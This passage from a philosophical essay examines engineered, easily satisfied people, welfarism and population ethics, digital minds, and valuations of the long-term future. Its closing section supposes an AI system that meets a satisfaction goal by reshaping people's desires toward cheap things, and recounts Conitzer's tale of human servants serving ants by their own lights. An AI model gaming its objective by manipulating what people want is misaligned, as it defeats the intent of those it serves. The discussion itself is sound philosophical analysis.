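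Chomanski draws almost the opposite conclusion from the designer's control. He discusses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's claim that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off too many of a child's options. Feinberg can make sense of this right because a baby already has a temperament and some potential talents, so the parents don't create all of its character. An artificial person may have no character apart from its design, so Chomanski finds it much harder to see how such a person could have this right.

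It would be odd if planners could avoid wronging people by controlling them more completely. A planner who chose half of Ivo's character might violate his right to an open future, while one who chose all of it would not. Pruss avoids this result, but his objection applies equally to Pia, since her designers chose her passions too. If he is right, there is something wrong with making even people who love knowledge and friendship, and the problem is not that they settle for too little.

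Chomanski doesn't think that designing servile people should generally be a crime, even if it is immoral. He finds Petersen's claim that it doesn't harm them "quite convincing", and argues that even a harmful design wouldn't justify punishment. He imagines that Clancy hears about the professor's slanted career advice and locks him in a utility closet. Clancy's response is excessive, and Chomanski thinks criminal punishment would be too, since it also relies on force. He says extreme servility might be an exception, such as that of a robot butler who would gladly die to spare its owner a 1 per cent risk of death, and suggests that different communities could decide where to draw the line.

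The comparison with Clancy proves too much. It would also be excessive for a customer to lock up a grocer who gave short weight, but that doesn't mean the law should let grocers cheat. And the professor misleads one student, who may later change her mind, whereas a factory could produce thousands of servants who would never change theirs.

### Does this help subjective theories?

Most of these critics don't base their objection on the servants being badly off. This helps subjectivists, who can say that Mab has an excellent life and that the people who made her acted wrongly. Subjectivists can then explain much of our discomfort as a correct judgment about the hatchery that we mistake for a judgment about her life.

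But the critics concede less than a subjectivist needs. Schwitzgebel need only grant that Klara's life is worth living. The argument against subjective theories is that engineered people don't fare *very well*, and a life can be well worth living yet far less good than others. Bales stipulates that his servants are joyful without agreeing that joy is all they need. He even suggests that being happy about their servitude might harm them further, because happiness is the wrong response to it.

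The designers' wrongdoing also doesn't explain why people feel sorry for Ivo, since many would feel just as sorry for him if his love of pegs came from a chance mutation. Far fewer will feel sorry for Pia, even if they agree with Pruss that nobody should have designed her. Our pity seems to depend on what the person ends up caring about rather than on what the designers did, so a subjectivist who blames the designers has explained only our anger.

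Subjectivists also have to explain why autonomy and self-respect matter. If Klara would be better off with more self-respect, then something she doesn't want is good for her, which counts against their theory. They can say that self-respect matters for some reason other than her well-being, but welfarists can't, because they think only well-being ultimately matters. Schwitzgebel expects classical utilitarians to disagree with him about happy servants. Welfarists could still worry about the effect on other people. Kant thought that a man who shoots his faithful old dog hardens himself against people, and owners who got used to Klara might start to expect the same devotion from their families. That would be a reason to be careful about where we put Klara, but it wouldn't give Klara herself a complaint.

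## Could everyone live well in a civilisation that has gone badly?

Suppose planners, without wronging anybody, fill a country with people like Odo, who always gets what he wants. A visitor might still find it a sad place, because nobody there has discovered, built or questioned anything for centuries. If the visitor agrees that every resident has an excellent life, they must think that the goodness of a world depends on more than how well its people are doing.

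The philosopher G. E. Moore described a cruder version of such a place in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Nobody there contemplates beauty or feels affection for anyone, but people get the greatest possible pleasure from endless sex with animals. Moore argued that Sidgwick, who held that pleasure alone is good for its own sake, would have to call this place "a heaven indeed" and want people to devote all their efforts to creating it. Moore found that view "as false as it is paradoxical".

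Heathwood adapts the example to desire theories by supposing that these people have the strongest possible desires for what they are doing. He then separates three claims: the people are very well off, their world is much better than ours, and we ought to bring it about. A theory of well-being implies only that the people are well off. We need a principle for valuing whole situations to reach the claim about the world, and a moral principle as well to reach the claim about what we ought to do.

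Heathwood concedes that separating the claims may not answer Moore himself, who was attacking a theory of what is good, not of what is good for people. This matters because many subjectivists about well-being also hold a theory of what is good.

### From good lives to a good world

*Welfarism* is the view that how good a world is depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. A welfarist also needs a rule for combining their well-being, and the simplest is addition. Odo scored 50 and Ruth, the ambitious architect, scored 16 on the desire theorist's sums of satisfied and frustrated desires. A country of a thousand Odos would score 50,000, and a country of a thousand Ruths would score 16,000.

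So anyone who accepts the desire theory, welfarism and addition must agree that the Odos' country is better. Anyone who also thinks we should always bring about the best available outcome must agree that we should create it. A welfarist who believes that people have rights, for example, can reject the second conclusion but not the first.

The usual refinements of welfarism don't change the ranking. Some welfarists care about equality, but the Odos are all equally well off. Others give extra weight to the worst off, but nobody in the Odos' country is badly off. Heathwood suggests that the value of a world may depend on whether people deserve their welfare. This helps explain what is wrong with a world of thriving terrorists, but Odo has done nothing to deserve less than Ruth.

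### How much would the missing goods have to be worth?

A desire theorist who prefers the Ruths' country must therefore believe in *impersonal value*, the value something adds to the world without benefiting anyone. Knowledge, achievement, variety and justice are the obvious candidates. For a thousand people, the Ruths' advantage in these goods would have to be worth more than 34,000 points, over twice the Ruths' total well-being.

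The Ruths' advantage may also count for less against the Odos' lead as the population grows, because a proof is not worth a thousand times as much in a country with a thousand times as many people. If the Ruths' advantage is fixed at 100,000 points, it outweighs the Odos' lead in countries of up to 2,941 people but not in larger ones. In a civilisation of billions, it would hardly matter.

Other impersonal goods might grow with the population, since each new person can achieve something. If each Ruth's achievements add more than 34 points to the world, the Ruths' country is better at any size. But then it is hard to see why achievements that Ruth cares about, and that add so much value to the world, should not count as good for *her*. An objective-list theorist will say they are good for her, and can explain the ranking without impersonal value.

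Heathwood's suggestion that the value of welfare may depend partly on whether its source is pointless avoids the difficulty about size. If Ruth's welfare counts in full, Odo's would have to count for less than 32 per cent of its face value for her country to come out ahead. That is a large discount, but several smaller ones could produce it. Suppose the Odos' country falls a quarter short of the Ruths' on each of knowledge, achievement, variety and justice. If we multiply Odo's 50 by three-quarters for each shortfall, it shrinks to 15.8, just below Ruth's 16.

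In *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay about how good the long-term future could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) propose multiplying in roughly this way. In their example, a future scores between 0.87 and 0.99 on five independent factors but 0.03 on a sixth. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. On this model, a civilisation can do very well on happiness and freedom and still lose nearly all its value through one flaw.

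The model explains why a contented civilisation might seem to have gone badly wrong rather than slightly wrong. But it gives strange results when people are miserable. Their well-being is negative, so multiplying it by a low score for knowledge brings it closer to zero. Suffering would then be less bad in an ignorant country than in a learned one, so anyone who uses the model needs a separate rule for misery.

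### Total, average and critical-level views

So far, the countries have had equal populations. When their sizes differ, the ranking depends on how we combine people's well-being. On the *total* view we add up everyone's scores, and on the *average* view we divide that sum by the number of people. On a *critical-level* view we subtract a fixed amount from each person's score before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its score is above that amount. The table includes a larger country of Odos with faint desires, who score only 10 each.

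| Country | People | Well-being of each | Total | Average | Sum with a critical level of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruths | 1,000 | 16 | 16,000 | 16 | 6,000 |
| Odos with moderate desires | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 | 40,000 |
| Odos with faint desires | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 0 |

For the two countries of a thousand, the gap is 34 points a head on every rule. At a critical level of 20, each Ruth counts as −4, so unless the Ruths' impersonal achievements make up for this shortfall, it would be better if nobody lived in their country.

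The rules disagree about the faint Odos. On the total view, their country is the best of the three. This is a mild case of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, in which enough barely good lives outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. The average and critical-level views rank their country last. These views therefore count against creating a great many people who are only just satisfied, but not against creating people whom planners have given strong desires and ample porridge.

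The average view is also uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that contented countries will produce the occasional reformer. If a single Ruth is born among the moderate Odos, she lowers the average, so her birth makes the country worse even though she is glad to be alive and harms nobody. On the total view, her birth makes the country better by 16 points.

### Can something be good if it benefits nobody?

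Earlier in *Hedonism*, Moore asks us to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see. One has exquisitely proportioned mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and the other is a heap of filth. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at natural beauty apart from anyone's contemplation of it. Moore thinks it is better that the beautiful world should exist, and that if we could do nothing better, it would be our duty to produce it. He grants that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would often matter more. But if beauty has any value when it affects nobody, welfarism is false.

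Many people share Moore's reaction, but it is hard to picture an unseen landscape without imagining ourselves looking at it, and the pleasure of doing so may influence our judgment. The example is also weak evidence about the planners' choice, because something that matters when no person's welfare is at stake may matter far too little to make up for 34 points per person.

Moore's principle of *organic unities* is more useful to a critic of the Odos' country. Sidgwick thought that if contemplating beauty has no value apart from the accompanying consciousness, the value must lie in that consciousness. Moore rejects the inference because a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts. Pleasure alone might be worth little and contemplation alone nothing, while pleasurable contemplation of beauty is worth a great deal. The critic can then say that Odo's satisfaction adds little value to the world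 because he is satisfied by nothing worthwhile. Hybrid theorists make a similar claim about what is good for Odo, but Moore's claim is about the value of the whole, so a subjectivist about well-being can accept it.

Sidgwick argued that when we think calmly, we can justify the importance we attach to beauty, knowledge and freedom only by their contribution to happiness. He thought it paradoxical to keep valuing a form of social order once we were certain it did nothing for the general happiness. A welfarist can add that if the Ruths' buildings make their country better without making any Ruth better off, it is hard to see who gains. Choosing the Ruths would give up a great deal of well-being for something that benefits none of them.

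That is a good objection to giving up any well-being at all for impersonal value, but it is less persuasive when no well-being has to be given up. Imagine a country of people like Pia, the mathematician whose designers gave her a love of proofs and friends, who score 50 each, as the Odos do. A welfarist who accepts the desire theory must be indifferent between the two countries, but most people would choose the Pias. The welfarist can reply that the Pias would be more likely to cure diseases or divert an asteroid. But if we stipulate that both countries are equally safe, most people would probably still choose the Pias.

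We can then lower the Pias' scores until the choice becomes difficult. Someone who switches to the Odos when the Pias fall to 45 thinks that the Pias' achievements are worth about five points per person, and should still prefer the Odos to the Ruths by a wide margin. To justify their view of the Odos' country, the visitor must therefore both reject welfarism and think that impersonal goods are very important compared with people's lives going well.

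### Minds that are cheap to satisfy

AI might one day make such choices practical. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss machine minds that could matter morally for their own sake and get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. One way to make them would be to give them preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody press a particular red button at least once.

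Philosophers often count a preference toward well-being only if the person endorses it, or if it comes with joy, stress or other emotions. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet these conditions. It could also want love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy close analogues of these wants in virtual reality. An objective-list theorist might doubt that the analogues amount to real love, knowledge or achievement. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could do better than we do by objective-list standards too, with deeper friendships and longer, more intricate projects.

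They are more cautious about superhumanly *strong* preferences, which a planner following the simple desire theory would also want. In standard decision theory, the strength of a preference is defined only relative to the same agent's other preferences. If we multiplied all the numbers representing an agent's preferences by a thousand, it would make the same choices. To compare the strength of Ruth's preferences with that of a digital mind's, we need some further measure, such as emotional intensity. We could give each agent's preferences equal weight, but then a thermostat might count for as much as a person.

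The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the paper conflates two ways in which digital minds might outweigh us. A single mind might be better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being, or a great many ordinary minds might outweigh us because they are easy to copy. The distinction matters for contented populations because copying Odo a million times increases total well-being without raising the average.

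Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, people should hand all their resources to such minds once they exist, even if humanity perishes. They prefer a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. For the utilitarian, this would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. People might find it more than 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger. This is a sensible way to divide the resources, but it leaves open what the digital minds should be like, so nearly everything could go to minds that delight in there being fourteen stars.

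Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what could still give human lives meaning if technology had solved our practical problems. A desire theorist who cares only about well-being can easily answer that people could learn to want whatever remained to be done. Those who find this answer too easy probably doubt either the desire theory or the claim that only well-being matters.

### Which futures are close to the best?

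Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures on a scale from extinction, at 0, to the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, at 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the two, and they call futures above that "mostly great". Their test case is a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything harmless, and at peace on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it. On an *easygoing* view of value, many futures are mostly great, including this one, while on a *fussy* view very few are.

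*No Easy Eutopia* points out that the main theories of well-being have similar practical implications today, since money, health and education help people on all of them. The theories would diverge in a civilisation that could design its inhabitants. A future full of "happiness machines", in constant bliss but without autonomy or growth, might be nearly the best possible if only experience matters, and almost worthless on an objective list theory. A future of friendship and striving might be a terrible waste of resources by the hedonist's standard. The paper also raises the possibility that people will engineer themselves and their offspring to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

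If value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources, as on the total view, even the common-sense utopia falls far short of the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The best future would also devote nearly all its resources to whatever use yields the most value, and repeat that use as often as possible.

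Combined with total welfarism, the actual-desire theory may leave room for only one kind of ideal future, in which the universe holds as many copies as it can support of whichever mind needs the fewest resources to be strongly satisfied. Variety would waste resources that could support more copies. This is surprising because the theory lets people want anything at all, and so seems the most tolerant.

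Some philosophers think there is a limit to how much value a future can have. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most versions of this view are also fussy. If we count good and bad things separately, and the good things soon approach their limit, even a tiny proportion of bad things can ruin a very large future. In their example, one part in 10²² is enough, because in a civilisation spread across 10²² stars that amounts to a whole star system of bad things. A manufactured population does well by this standard, since its designers can prevent every frustration, whereas free people will always disappoint themselves and one another. Only views that pool good and bad before applying the limit are easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find these implausible for other reasons.

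People may be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns that measuring futures as fractions of the best one can make the rest sound barren, when even our own world without any harm or pain might score a tiny fraction. The Odos' country could likewise be a very good place and still a huge missed opportunity.

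### What would count as success for an AI?

Suppose a government tells a powerful AI system to make a thousand Ruths as satisfied as possible. If the system helps each Ruth satisfy her four frustrated desires, her score rises from 16 to 80. If it deletes those desires, her score rises to 48. If it replaces them with equally strong desires for porridge and supplies the porridge, her score again rises to 80.

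A system instructed to satisfy people's desires could do so equally well by giving them concert halls or porridge, provided they want what they get, and porridge is cheaper. It could then strengthen every desire that it can easily satisfy. This would follow the instruction correctly, because satisfaction is a match between what people want and how things are, and the system can produce a match by changing either. Even a welfarist who held only that a change is good if it makes everyone better off would have to approve, because the desire theory counts everyone in Ruth's position as better off.

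The government could instead tell the system to satisfy only the desires that people have now. That would protect these Ruths, but the system could still design their children.

We may also struggle to write better instructions for an AI system far cleverer than we are. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer illustrates why by imagining that ants have got humans to serve them, and writing these humans' memoirs. In one, humans who find it deeply satisfying to kill anteaters breed the animals on vast farms and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. In another, the servants may do only what ants can recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. They are therefore not allowed to develop a cure for the fungus that is killing the ants,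 even though they understand it.

A later memoir describes humans who treat the ant hill as sacred. They spread through the galaxy to protect it, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. This is quite like the country that troubled our visitor. The ants are safe and have what they want, and anyone who is disappointed by this is judging it by possibilities that mean nothing to the ants.

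In the last memoir, a Council tries to determine what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question is meaningful, since ants that understood so much would have to be very different from ants. If the Council maximised pleasure minus pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants rather than the ants' view. Ideal-desire theorists had the same problem with Joss, the lift operator, whose better-informed self would have needed a different brain.

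None of Conitzer's humans breeds ants that are easier to please, although that might be simpler than curing the fungus. Whether breeding them would count as serving the ants depends on the theory of well-being the humans follow. Likewise, whether an AI system would serve us by making us easier to please depends on the theory it follows.

| Theory | How the AI could succeed by shaping people | What it would still have to provide |
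|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Make them enjoy whatever is cheap | Pleasure, even in a simulation |
| Actual-desire theory | Make them strongly want what they will get | A world that really matches their desires |
| Ideal-desire theory | Give them temperaments that more information won't unsettle | Whatever they would still want if they were informed |
| Endorsement theory with Sumner's conditions | Give them standards that their lives meet | Honest information and no indoctrination |
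| Value-fulfilment theory | Give them modest values that fit together | Chances to live up to those values |
| Objective-list and hybrid theories | Make them love knowledge and friendship | Real knowledge, friends and achievements |

If a subjective theory is true, a system that designs people can make nearly everything in the last column easy to supply. It can't if an objective list theory is true, but then somebody has to write the list, and a mistake in it could spoil the lives of a whole civilisation. For example, an AI system that left pleasure off the list might fill the future with people who are knowledgeable and accomplished but unhappy.

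Designers who don't know which theory is true could look for plans that succeed on all of them. Helping Ruth get her concert halls built would probably pass, but giving her a taste for porridge would fail on an objective list. The same reasoning favours making Pias over Odos if both need the same resources, since the desire theorist is indifferent and the objective-list theorist prefers Pias. But the resources needed to give one Pia a library, talented colleagues and problems hard enough to interest her could probably keep a great many Odos in porridge. A welfarist who accepts both the desire theory and the total view would then have to choose the Odos.
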